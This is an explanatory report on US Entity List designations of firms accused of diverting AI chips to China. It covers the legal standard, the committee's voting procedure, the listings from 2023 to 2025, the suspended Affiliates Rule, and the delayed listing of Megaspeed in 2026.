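# US Entity List designations against firms that divert AI chips to China

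## What an Entity List designation does and how it is decided

The Entity List is a public register of foreign companies, institutions, people and addresses that may not receive certain American goods without a licence from the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs and enforces export controls, keeps the list as a supplement to its rulebook, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). From 2023 to 2025 BIS listed server makers, subsidiaries and procurement firms that it accused of obtaining advanced chips for Chinese artificial intelligence and supercomputing, including the server maker Inspur and six of its subsidiaries. In November 2026 it listed Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, over concerns about diversion, which means passing controlled goods to a user or use that the exporter had no authority to supply.

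Once a firm is on the Entity List, exports to it require a licence, which the US government usually refuses. The listing is not a conviction and carries no fine. Its effect depends on what the firm could lawfully buy beforehand, which for Chinese buyers of AI chips was already very little.

### The test for listing

The present test for designation dates from August 2008, when the Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Authorization To Impose License Requirements for Exports or Reexports* (2008). The Bureau's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*, which contains the current version, requires "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that a foreign party has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, is doing so, or poses a significant risk of doing so.

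BIS can therefore list a firm on the basis of risk alone. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), a news report on the Megaspeed rule, says that BIS cited a significant risk that the seven firms were or would become involved in diverting advanced computing goods. BIS did not state that any diversion had happened.

BIS proposed the rule in June 2007 and mostly rejected commenters' requests to narrow it. Some asked it to limit one of the grounds to imminent and serious violations of the EAR. BIS answered that imminence is part of the standard for temporary denial orders, which are a different instrument. A former government employee who had worked on licence reviews complained that much intelligence was outdated or poor, and wanted the committee to use only intelligence certified by the Director of National Intelligence. BIS refused to exclude information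 by age or source and left the committee to judge reliability case by case. It also confirmed that the conduct need not break any US law, or even involve goods under US control. The facts must be specific, but § 744.11 does not require anyone to publish them.

The section gives five examples of qualifying conduct. Three concern terrorism and conventional weapons. The two that fit chip diversion are obstructing an end-use check (an on-site visit to confirm that the location and use of exported goods match what the buyer declared) and engaging in conduct that poses a risk of violating the EAR, where the committee thinks that reviewing shipments in advance would help prevent violations. A firm can also qualify through circumstances outside its control, such as its government persistently preventing US officials from carrying out checks. BIS may not list a US person under this section, so it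 can list only the foreign parties in a diversion chain, and American sellers have to be dealt with by other means.

### What a listing restricts

Each entry sets out the firm's names and addresses, the goods that need a licence and the policy for reviewing applications. Megaspeed's entry covers all items subject to the EAR. According to *EAR Part 744*, a set of BIS training slides by Tongele, Johnson and colleagues, these include goods leaving the United States, American-made goods already abroad, foreign goods with more than a minimal share of controlled US content, and some foreign goods made directly with controlled US software, technology or equipment. A listing on those terms requires a licence even for an ordinary desktop computer or a spare power supply, which another buyer in the same city might get without one.

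The requirement applies whenever the listed firm is a party to the transaction, whether as buyer, consignee or end user. It therefore covers exports to a listed intermediary, here meaning a firm that buys, assembles, resells or hosts chips for somebody else, even if the final customer is not listed.

A listed firm also loses access to licence exceptions, which let exporters ship some controlled goods without applying for a licence, unless its entry restores them. The Bureau of Industry and Security keeps few exceptions in § 744.16, the companion provision, other than one for the safety of civil aircraft in India and Pakistan.

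The exporter must then apply for a license, and the application is reviewed under the policy stated in the entry. Two common policies are "presumption of denial", which BIS used for Megaspeed, and "policy of denial". Neither § 744.11 nor § 744.16 defines these terms. On an ordinary reading, a presumption of denial lets the applicant try to show that the sale is harmless, while a policy of denial means the application will be refused. The difference may be smaller in practice, because exporters who expect a refusal tend not to apply. A rough measure of this effect comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which moved some chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result, because industry is more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

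Some entries also carry a footnote 4 mark, which extends the licence requirement to certain foreign-made items produced with US technology, even if they never enter the United States. The wording is stricter than for footnote 1, another mark on the list, because it mentions only a licence, whereas exporters may use licence exceptions for footnote 1 items. For the most advanced AI chips, footnote 4 probably adds less than it seems to, because a separate rule already brings foreign-made advanced computing items under US control worldwide. Its main effect would then be on less advanced foreign-made components, which a server maker needs in quantity.

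These restrictions apply to exports, re-exports and transfers within a country. Section 744.11 does not require a firm to surrender machines it already owns, but replacement parts subject to the EAR will need a licence.

### What a listing adds to the chip controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, whether or not it has listed the buyer. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to supply advanced computing items to any firm whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule therefore covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. Exporters had begun to ask whether it still applied after the confusion over the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025 that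 BIS announced four months later it would not enforce. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that the rule still applied in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

For a Chinese firm that already could not buy AI chips freely, a listing extends the licence requirement from chips to all other items covered by its Entity List entry. It also removes the licence exceptions that the May guidance leaves available for some transactions.

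A designation also publishes the firm's name. Checking a name against a public list is much easier than working out who ultimately owns a customer, which the headquarters rule requires of exporters and which a buyer intent on diversion will hide. BIS can also list an address alone, when several listed firms share it or when BIS does not know who operates there, and the license requirement then applies to every firm using that address. A new company at a new address, however, is not on the list. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which would cover firms at least 50 percent owned by listed parties, would partly address this gap, but BIS has suspended it until 10 January 2027, most recently through its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

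The January 2026 licence policy made listings matter more for access to chips themselves. BIS now reviews applications to export chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 from the United States to users in China and Macau case by case. A chip qualifies if its total processing performance (BIS's measure of computing speed, weighted by the length of the numbers the chip handles) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The seller must certify, among other conditions, that its shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States, that the recipient will screen remote users, and that no end-user control prohibits the sale. An unlisted company in China may therefore be able to obtain H200s, but a listed one is also subject to the refusal policy in its own entry. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese subsidiaries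 in third countries.

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its controls to chips that never enter China. A listing controls the movement of goods, but a Chinese company that rents computing time in a foreign data centre receives no goods. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence when they know that chips will go to a data centre providing a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, counted across linked sites, or roughly 570 chips at the January policy's performance ceiling. The control also covers a data centre that takes on such customers after the chips have arrived. Morrison Foerster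 describes some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier remote-access arrangements as contestable.

The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting conditions. BIS said that foreign persons who help to evade the rule could be added to the Entity List, among other consequences.

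The Megaspeed listing was due for publication on 25 November 2026, six days after the five-country requirement took effect on 19 November. Before the 19th, BIS enforced no general licence requirement on chips bound for a Singapore company without a parent in Macau or a D:5 country, so a listing in October could by itself have required a licence for such a company's chip purchases. By 25 November that requirement was already in place. The listing added a presumption of denial, removed licence exceptions, and extended licensing to the company's other American goods.

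### How the committee votes

The End-User Review Committee (ERC), an interagency body, decides Entity List designations under the procedure in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*. Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. According to the BIS web page *End-User Review Committee (ERC)*, the Treasury is consulted but has no vote. The Treasury can also influence chip policy outside the committee. The BIS announcement *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the November rule on remote access as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

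Any participating agency may propose a listing to the chair, who circulates the proposal to the other agencies. The committee must vote within 30 days of circulation unless all members agree to postpone. A majority vote is enough to add a firm, but the vote to remove one must be unanimous.

If all four departments vote, a majority is three. Commerce therefore needs two other departments to list a firm, and State, Defense and Energy can together list one over Commerce's objection. The supplement gives the chair no tie-breaking vote. If a proposal has no majority by the deadline, as in a two-two split, it goes up to the next level, the Advisory Committee on Export Policy. Any department that disagrees with a result, even if it was the only one to dissent, can also take the case there, then to the Export Administration Review Board, and in principle to the President.

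Three departments have to agree to add a firm to the list, but a single department can block its removal, at least until a department that wants the firm off escalates the matter. A firm listed on thin evidence could therefore stay on the list after most of the people who voted to add it have lost confidence in that decision.

The 30-day limit covers only part of the process. It starts when the chair circulates a proposal. Supplement No. 5 sets no deadline for circulating a proposal, or for BIS to draft and publish the amendment to the list after the decision. Commerce controls both of those steps, so it has considerably more power over the timing of a designation than over the decision itself, where it has one of four votes.

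Supplement No. 5 has no step for warning the firm or hearing its side before the vote, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such rules from the usual public notice and comment. One practical reason is that a warned firm could stockpile. The committee can also act without a public listing. BIS may tell an individual exporter, in an "is informed" letter, that sales to a particular customer need a licence. A firm's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that the government has not restricted sales to it.

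After its listing is published, a firm may ask the chair in writing to remove or change its entry. The member agencies vote under the same timetable. BIS may remove a firm that has stopped the conduct and is unlikely to resume it, or that no longer poses a significant risk. The reply must state the decision and that it is final, but the supplement does not require reasons. The firm cannot appeal further within the agency. The committee also reviews the list on its own initiative. BIS tells exporters that these reviews are annual, although the regulation specifies only "regular reviews".

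### How enforcement findings reach the committee

Agents of BIS's Office of Export Enforcement (OEE) investigate suspected export violations. OEE has no separate seat on the committee, and only participating agencies can propose a listing, so its findings would ordinarily arrive as a Commerce proposal. According to Tongele and colleagues, the chair then distributes the recommendation, sets the agenda and drafts the memorandum that records the decision. A firm can be listed before the investigation has finished or a prosecutor has brought charges. Another department can also propose a firm based on its own information, whatever stage OEE has reached.

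End-use checks provide information more regularly. If officials cannot complete a check for reasons outside the US government's control, for example because they cannot find the company or it cannot account for the goods, BIS may add the firm to a separate Unverified List. Exporters then cannot use licence exceptions for that firm and must get a written statement from it about the end use and its willingness to accept a check. Firms send removal requests to BIS's Office of Enforcement Analysis, and the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement decides them.

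A firm can move from the Unverified List to the Entity List if its government keeps blocking the check. If the firm itself lies to the inspectors or stalls them, the committee can list it directly, provided its conduct is linked to the check's failure. BIS's enforcement arm can restrict a firm through the Unverified List on Commerce's authority alone, but Commerce needs votes from other departments to add a firm to the Entity List.

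The regulations do not show how long proposals wait before the chair circulates them, how often the departments split, or what shares of listings begin with OEE cases and with intelligence reports. In the Megaspeed case, accounts differ on who held up the listing.

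## Which firms were listed from 2023 to 2025, and on what grounds

BIS publishes the committee's additions as rules in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal. It names the firms in each rule and gives its ground for listing them, usually in a sentence or two. The table covers 55 firms and institutes listed for reasons related to AI chips, AI models or supercomputing, in six rules issued between March 2023 and September 2025. It leaves out firms that the same rules added for reasons related to missiles, drones and other matters. In the table, "acquiring" includes attempts to acquire.

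| In force | Firms | Stated ground | Licence policy | Footnote 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March 2023 | Inspur Group, Loongson, 4Paradigm and three research bodies | Acquiring US goods for China's military modernisation | Presumption of denial | Yes |
| 11 April 2024 | Linkzol, Xi'an Like, Beijing Anwise, Sitonholy | Acquiring US goods for China's military modernisation; the first two also for military-intelligence users | Presumption of denial | No |
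| 16 January 2025 | Sophgo and 15 others | Developing advanced chips that further weapons and surveillance; supplying Chinese public security; risk of diversion to Huawei | Presumption of denial | Yes |
| 16 January 2025 | Zhipu and nine related firms | Advancing military modernisation through AI research | Presumption of denial | No |
| 25 March 2025 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Beijing Innovation Wisdom | Acquiring US goods for military modernisation; developing AI models and chips for defence | Presumption of denial | Yes |
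| 25 March 2025 | Six Inspur subsidiaries | Contributing to Inspur's supercomputers for military use, particularly by acquiring US goods | Policy of denial | Yes |
| 25 March 2025 | Nettrix, Suma Technology, Suma-USI, Henan Dingxin | Helping to develop exascale supercomputers; manufacturing for Sugon | Policy of denial | Yes |
| 12 September 2025 | Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics, five related firms, Sino IC | Acquiring US goods for military modernisation; working in advanced computing and chips; supplying China's military and security services | Presumption of denial | Two of the seven |

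The term "intermediary" has so far been used broadly enough to include server makers. Strictly, an intermediary is a firm that buys or resells chips for another user without building them into its own product. At most four of the 55 fit this definition, all listed in April 2024. Another 11 are server makers, counting the whole Inspur group and the four firms tied to Sugon. Sixteen are end users, here meaning research institutes and AI developers that would run the chips themselves. The other 24 are chip designers and the firms that BIS listed alongside them. The sorting is rough, since BIS accuses the Beijing academy and Beijing Innovation Wisdom jointly of developing both AI models and chips.

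### The four suppliers of April 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to and Revision of Entry on the Entity List* (2024) gives a ground for listing Linkzol, Xi'an Like, Beijing Anwise and Sitonholy that does not mention chips. The link to AI comes from Kevin Kurland, a Commerce Department export enforcement official, who spoke at a Senate hearing on 10 April 2024, the day the government posted the rule. He said the firms were "involved with providing AI chips to China's military modernization programs" (The Japan Times, 2024).

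In the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' hearing transcript, *Improving Export Controls Enforcement* (2025), Kurland credits Export Enforcement with adding many Chinese, Russian and Iranian procurement firms to the list, "including ones announced just this morning". The rule that listed the four chip suppliers also covered firms buying for Iran, so he may not have meant all four. His remark still suggests that some of these listings start with Commerce's own enforcement staff.

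Sitonholy has the clearest record as an intermediary. The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* describes it as one of a few "elite-level" distributors of Nvidia's data-centre products in China. In 2022 a cyber unit of the Chinese military in Guangdong chose Sitonholy to supply fast data-processing accelerators for 780,000 yuan, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA has tried to get around chip export controls*. The procurement records do not show whether Sitonholy delivered them. The American chip controls began in October 2022, so it may have bid before exporters needed a licence for such chips. China's commerce ministry called the April listings "abusive" and a weaponisation of export controls.

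Many more firms than these four have offered chips to the Chinese military. The Star's *China’s military and government buy Nvidia chips despite US ban* (2024) describes a Reuters review of tender documents, which found that military bodies, state AI institutes and universities had bought small batches of banned Nvidia chips over the previous year from largely unknown suppliers. A later analysis by the data firm WireScreen, reported by The Wire China, covered more than 3,800 military tenders from 2019 to 2025. Military units and academies asked for specific models 540 times, and nearly half of those requests were for Nvidia's A100 and A800. The bidders ranged from traditional defence suppliers to companies with one employee, whose owners can respond to a listing by registering another company.

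BIS has listed other go-betweens, but not expressly for AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), a September rule, lists GMC Semiconductor and Jicun Semiconductor for buying American chipmaking equipment for two units of SMIC, the Chinese chip manufacturer, without the required licence. It also lists four NetForward companies on the ground that they pose a risk of circumvention and diversion to listed parties, but it doesn't specify any goods. In March 2025 BIS also listed two Chinese firms for selling products to listed parties including Huawei and its chip affiliate HiSilicon, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025). The announcement does not specify the products. If they were AI chips, there would be six strict intermediaries.

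### Chip designers and AI developers

The Sophgo listing concerns diversion, although the chips were probably not American. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), in force from 16 January, covers 14 firms in China and two in Singapore, partly on the ground that they pose a risk of diversion to Huawei. Three months earlier, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had told the US government that one of its chips had reportedly been found in Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor, according to NTD's *US Blacklists Companies, Tightens Export Rules to Prevent Diversion of Chips* (2025). That discovery is probably the background to the listing, though the rule does not mention it. If so, the worry would be that a Chinese designer orders chips from a foreign factory and Huawei ends up with them. In its press material, BIS gave the broader reason that the firms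 were acting "at the behest of Beijing" to further China's own production of advanced chips.

BIS added Zhipu, which develops AI models, to the list on the same day. In the notice in the Federal Register (2025), BIS bases the listing of Zhipu and its nine related firms solely on their AI research, which it believes advances China's military modernisation. It does not accuse them of acquiring American goods, diverting anything or evading a control.

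The September 2025 rule added Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics and its related firms. BIS gave Shanghai Fudan and Sino IC footnote 4 designations because both are involved in producing high-performance chips, including for AI. It said Shanghai Fudan had also supplied technology to Russian military users. Counting the chip designer Biren, which BIS listed in October 2023 under a rule outside the table, would add at least one more name to this group.

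BIS does not explain why it applied footnote 4 to some AI developers, including 4Paradigm and the Beijing academy, but not to others, including Zhipu.

### The rule of 25 March 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 80 entities on 25 March 2025. Its announcement lists 13 for nuclear activities outside international safeguards, seven for ballistic missiles, 27 for acquiring American goods for military modernisation (with ties to work such as hypersonic weapons), seven for quantum technology, two for sales to listed parties, two for Iranian procurement, and ten for links to a South African flying school that trains Chinese military pilots. *Additions to the Entity List* (BIS, 2025), a separate rule, covers the remaining 12, which are the AI and supercomputing firms.

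BIS gives three grounds for the 12 listings. It accuses the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Beijing Innovation Wisdom of acquiring or trying to acquire American goods for China's military modernisation, and of developing large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes.

The six Inspur subsidiaries are Inspur Electronic Information Industry (also known as IEIT Systems), its similarly named companies in Beijing and Hong Kong, Inspur (HK) Electronics, Inspur Software and Inspur Taiwan. BIS listed them for contributing to Inspur's development of supercomputers for military use, particularly by acquiring or trying to acquire American goods for supercomputer projects of the Chinese government or military. As published, BIS's allegation is that Inspur bought parts for machines it built itself and that those machines went to the government or military. BIS does not describe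 a smuggling route for graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI, or name any chip, seller, transit country, quantity or date.

The other four firms are Nettrix, Suma Technology, Suma-USI and Henan Dingxin. BIS listed them for helping to develop exascale supercomputers, which perform at least a quintillion calculations a second, and for providing significant manufacturing capacity to Sugon, a Chinese server manufacturer. BIS had listed Sugon in 2019 for building supercomputers used by the military. The four firms' work for a listed firm on a project of military value was enough for BIS to list them without citing any acquisition of American goods.

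BIS applies a policy of denial to licence applications involving the ten server firms. This is nominally stricter than the presumption of denial it applied to Inspur's parent in 2023 and to the two AI organisations listed in the same rule as the server firms. BIS does not explain the difference.

The rule took effect on 25 March, three days before its publication in the Federal Register. Under a savings clause, goods already aboard a carrier that day under actual orders could continue to their destination on the old terms until 24 April, after which any not yet delivered needed a licence. The clause covered only goods that exporters could previously ship without a licence or under a licence exception. It therefore helped a supplier with ordinary server parts at sea, but it did not cover advanced AI chips, which already needed a licence for China.

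ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list* included responses the next day. The Beijing academy said it was "shocked" that the US had listed a private non-profit research institution, called the decision wrong and "without any factual basis", and asked the US to withdraw it. Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, said the United States was violating international law and abusing export controls to "unjustly suppress Chinese enterprises". The report has no response from Inspur. Outsiders cannot judge the academy's denial because BIS did not publish the facts the academy disputes.

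### The gap between Inspur's parent and its subsidiaries

Two years before the March 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2023) listed the parent company, Inspur Group Co., Ltd., but none of its subsidiaries. At the time, Inspur was the world's second-largest maker of AI servers and supplied over half of those sold in China, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Inspur and 27 other Chinese entities added to U.S. trade blacklist*. Shares in the group's publicly traded units still fell on the news.

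BIS applied a "legally distinct" standard. Restrictions on a listed company also covered its branches in the same country, even those trading under another name, because they were legally the same company. A subsidiary was a separate legal person, so the restrictions did not apply to it until BIS listed it by name. From March 2023 to March 2025, an exporter could therefore sell to Inspur Electronic Information Industry on the same terms as to any other unlisted Chinese firm, provided that the parent was not a party to the sale. Advanced AI chips needed a licence in any case, but most other server components did not.

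The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke read the 2025 additions as an attempt to close a loophole that leading Republicans had criticised for years. The firm also pointed to an Inspur affiliate in the United States that had reportedly been using Nvidia's most advanced chips. BIS could not have added that affiliate under § 744.11, which does not extend to US persons. Naming six subsidiaries also left the standard unchanged, so Inspur could still set up a new subsidiary that was not on the list.

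### The Affiliates Rule and its suspension

Six months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to replace the standard with *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025). BIS wrote that the old approach could enable diversion through newly created companies, and that it had put substantial effort into issuing further rules to list affiliates one at a time.

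From 29 September 2025, Entity List restrictions automatically applied to any foreign company owned 50 percent or more by listed parties. BIS took the threshold from the Treasury, which has long used it for financial sanctions. Holdings are added together, so two listed companies that each owned 25 percent of a third would bring it under the rule. Indirect ownership also counts. If a listed company owns half of one firm, and that firm owns half of another, both are covered, although the listed company's effective share of the second is only a quarter. If a company's listed owners are under different terms, the strictest apply.

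This shifted work from BIS to exporters. BIS warned that the government's screening list would no longer include every restricted company, and that exporters would be strictly liable, so they could face penalties even if they did not know who owned the buyer. An exporter who could not establish a listed firm's share in the buyer had to resolve the question, apply for a licence or find an applicable exception before shipping. A significant minority stake held by a listed firm was a warning sign that called for further checks. The committee could exempt particular affiliates.

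The rule would have only partly solved the Inspur problem. Whether it would have covered all six subsidiaries depends on how much of each the parent owns, which BIS does not give. The committee can still list an affiliate by name if listed firms own less than 50 percent of it. The rule would have done less about suppliers like those listed in April 2024, because an independent distributor may not have a listed owner, and a front company can put its shares in someone else's name.

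The rule extending end-user controls to affiliates was in force for six weeks. The United States agreed to suspend it as part of a trade deal with China announced on 1 November 2025, according to International Trade Insights (2025). Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), the suspension ran from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, and the controls were to return automatically the next day. BIS estimated that exporters would submit 245 fewer licence applications during the year, a figure that excludes sales they would have dropped under the controls without applying.

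On 5 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed an extension that keeps the Affiliates Rule suspended until 10 January 2027, and gave no reason. While the rule is suspended, the legally distinct standard applies again. On 9 November, China announced that it would extend the suspension of several of its own measures for two months, including export controls on 16 American entities. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, links both countries' extensions to a trade call on 6 November, the day after BIS filed its extension. The matching length suggests that the two governments had already agreed on the exchange before the call, and that the return of the Affiliates Rule now depends on trade negotiations at least as much as on BIS's view of diversion.

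### What the rules leave out

The stated grounds are too general to show what most of these firms did. BIS uses nearly the same phrase, about acquiring American goods to support China's military modernisation, for a server maker, an Nvidia distributor, an AI institute and a chip designer. BIS does not allege in any of the grounds in the table that a firm had already diverted AI chips. It comes closest in the Sophgo rule, where it cites a risk of diversion to Huawei.

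BIS can give more specific reasons, as it did for GMC and Jicun, where it identified the type of equipment, the two recipients and the missing licence. The January 2025 rule that covers Zhipu has one sentence of reasons for ten AI firms, followed by a full paragraph on why the committee was removing three Indian nuclear organisations. BIS may be vague about chip cases to protect intelligence sources or open investigations, or because its evidence is thin. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the committee's files and vote counts are not public.

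BIS sometimes makes mistakes in company names, which matters because exporters apply the Entity List largely by searching for names. In the Sophgo rule, BIS refers to one company as Chengdu Suanfeng in its explanation and Chengdu Suanze in the entry itself. In March 2025 it added a company to the list under the misspelled name "Suma Techology". The September 2025 rule corrected typographical errors in 27 older entries.

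BIS publishes nothing about firms that the committee considered but did not list. The 55 may include so few strict intermediaries because agencies seldom proposed them, the committee voted proposals down, or BIS dealt with such firms through private letters to their suppliers.

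## How the Megaspeed investigation became a listing

For most firms that BIS has listed over AI chips, the public record is a sentence or two of official reasons. The record on Megaspeed is much fuller because two departments published a timeline of the investigation and a cabinet member complained on television that Commerce had not listed the company.

Megaspeed bought Nvidia chips and rented out computing power. The technology news site The Information reported that Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary had shipped at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China over two years, as Rogelberg notes in *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* (2026). Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. Bot Mutiny found no report of criminal charges against the company as of 24 November 2026.

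### From the first lead to the criminal inquiry

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) published a timeline of the investigation in a joint statement dated 16 November. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024, after it detected suspicious activity while monitoring for semiconductor diversion. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials did an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation.

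Commerce therefore took at most 18 months to get from a first lead to an on-site check. BIS listed the company 17 months after the check.

The departments do not give the result of the check, though it would help explain the delay. If the inspectors found the chips where Megaspeed had declared them, BIS had a weaker case for listing in the summer of 2025. If Megaspeed obstructed the inspectors or could not account for the chips, the End-User Review Committee (ERC) could have listed the company at once, since it needs only reasonable cause. The departments' statement also does not mention the Entity List, although by then the main complaint against Commerce was that Megaspeed was not on it.

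According to a New York Times account summarised in Stanciuc (2026), *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the Commerce agents on the case in August 2025. He wrote that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce responsible for BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to keep following the rules strictly, according to a Commerce official. Some officials still thought that the contact broke procedure and could taint the case. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) also attributes the pause to a request from Justice.

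The reported facts support only the order of events, not the suggestion in the headline of Stanciuc's article that Nvidia's lawyer got the inquiry stopped. The Justice Department may have stepped in because of the email, or because prosecutors usually want control of the evidence once a case turns criminal. The joint statement does not settle this, since the departments complain of inaccurate public reporting but do not identify the errors or mention the email or the pause.

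### Whether a prosecution has to delay a listing

Prosecutors can have good reasons to want a listing delayed. Once a company is listed, it and its suppliers know that the government suspects them, and they may move goods or delete messages. A listing also commits the government to a public position before a court has heard any evidence. If Commerce's agents and prosecutors both keep interviewing people, witnesses may give inconsistent accounts, which defence lawyers can use at trial.

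While the government waits, the company can keep buying chips. Prosecuting it for past shipments may take years, but a listing restricts future ones.

The listing rules do not require a listing to wait for a criminal investigation, or an investigation to wait for a listing. Neither § 744.11 nor Supplement No. 5 exempts firms under criminal investigation, and the ERC's standard of proof is far below a criminal court's. BIS listed Megaspeed while the criminal investigation was still open. The Justice Department has no seat on the committee, so it could ask for a delay but not vote for one.

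The case for secrecy was also fairly weak after June 2025. By then American and Singaporean officials had visited Megaspeed and questioned its chief executive, and the company's main chip supplier had stopped selling to it. Prosecutors may still have worried about evidence and witnesses, but a listing would hardly have alerted Megaspeed to the investigation.

The reported pause covered the work of Commerce's agents. None of the accounts describes a pause at the ERC, where State or Defense could have proposed listing Megaspeed based on their own information. BIS could also have restricted sales quietly by sending "is informed" letters to particular suppliers, but whether it did so is not public.

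### The dispute over the delay

Megaspeed became widely known in early November 2026 through reports about links between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive. On 11 November, *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at the White House over the Commerce Department's inaction. According to Rogelberg's summary of the report, Lutnick had spent months "undoing" efforts to hold Megaspeed accountable.

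Bessent made part of the complaint publicly two days later, in a CNBC interview. He said the Treasury, War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), State and the US Trade Representative had favoured listing Megaspeed "for months", Lotz reports in *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick* (2026). "But Commerce has the pen," he added, and told the interviewer to ask Commerce about its internal processes. Asked about the confrontation, he neither confirmed nor denied it, saying "we don't repeat conversations in the Situation Room".

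He also criticised Nvidia, asking whether it had known its client and made a robust effort to avoid selling to shell companies. Nvidia said it had recently formed a committee to oversee trade compliance and national security risks, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), which carries a Reuters report.

Commerce did not immediately respond to Lotz or to Rogelberg. Its fullest defence is in the joint statement, where the two departments credit the investigation to Commerce's "excellent work" under Lutnick. They add that prosecutors under the Trump administration have charged 17 defendants in six investigations over alleged semiconductor smuggling worth billions of dollars. They also say that Commerce's monetary penalties in export control cases have risen eighteenfold compared with the Biden administration. These figures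 are relevant to whether the government pursues smugglers, but not to Bessent's complaint, which was about a listing.

After Commerce added Megaspeed to the Entity List, Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, said the department still had to explain why it had taken so long. Democratic lawmakers opened an inquiry into Nvidia's influence over the department's investigation.

The agencies Bessent listed probably did not form a majority under the ERC's rules. The Trade Representative is not a member of the committee. The Treasury takes part only where appropriate, and BIS describes it as consulted without a vote. State and Defense would then have had two of the four votes and needed Energy or Commerce to join them. None of the accounts gives Energy's position. If the Treasury did have a vote on Megaspeed, the agencies on Bessent's list would have had three of the five votes, which is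 enough.

State and Defense could have pressed for a listing even without a majority. Either could have proposed it and, once the chair had circulated the proposal, insisted on a vote within 30 days. If the vote had split two-two, the proposal would have failed, but either department could have escalated the case to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy. No public account describes a formal proposal, a vote or an escalation before November 2026. The two departments may have supported a listing without pressing for one, perhaps because they accepted that the criminal case should come first.

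Commerce controls the timing before and after the vote, so "Commerce has the pen" describes those stages more accurately than the vote itself. Rogelberg's account that the decision lay with Lutnick is therefore wrong about the formal vote but may be right in practice.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS filed the rule on 23 November, ten days after Bessent's interview. Either the committee had already voted by then or it moved very quickly. The seven firms, as Bot Mutiny lists them, are:

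| Country in the listing | Firms |
|---|---|
| Singapore | Megaspeed International, Swiftdata, Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) |
| Malaysia | Speedmatrix, MSFusion, PT Megaspeed International |
| Thailand | Megaspeed (Thailand) |

A Commerce official told Reuters that all seven had some link to Megaspeed. *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Swiftdata owns Megaspeed and that Speedmatrix is its Malaysian subsidiary. BIS named the owner and the subsidiaries in one rule, whereas it listed Inspur's subsidiaries two years after their parent. Because the Affiliates Rule was suspended, BIS had to name each company for the restrictions to apply. It also listed "7Road International" as an alias of both the Singaporean and the Thai Megaspeed companies, which helps exporters who screen customers by name.

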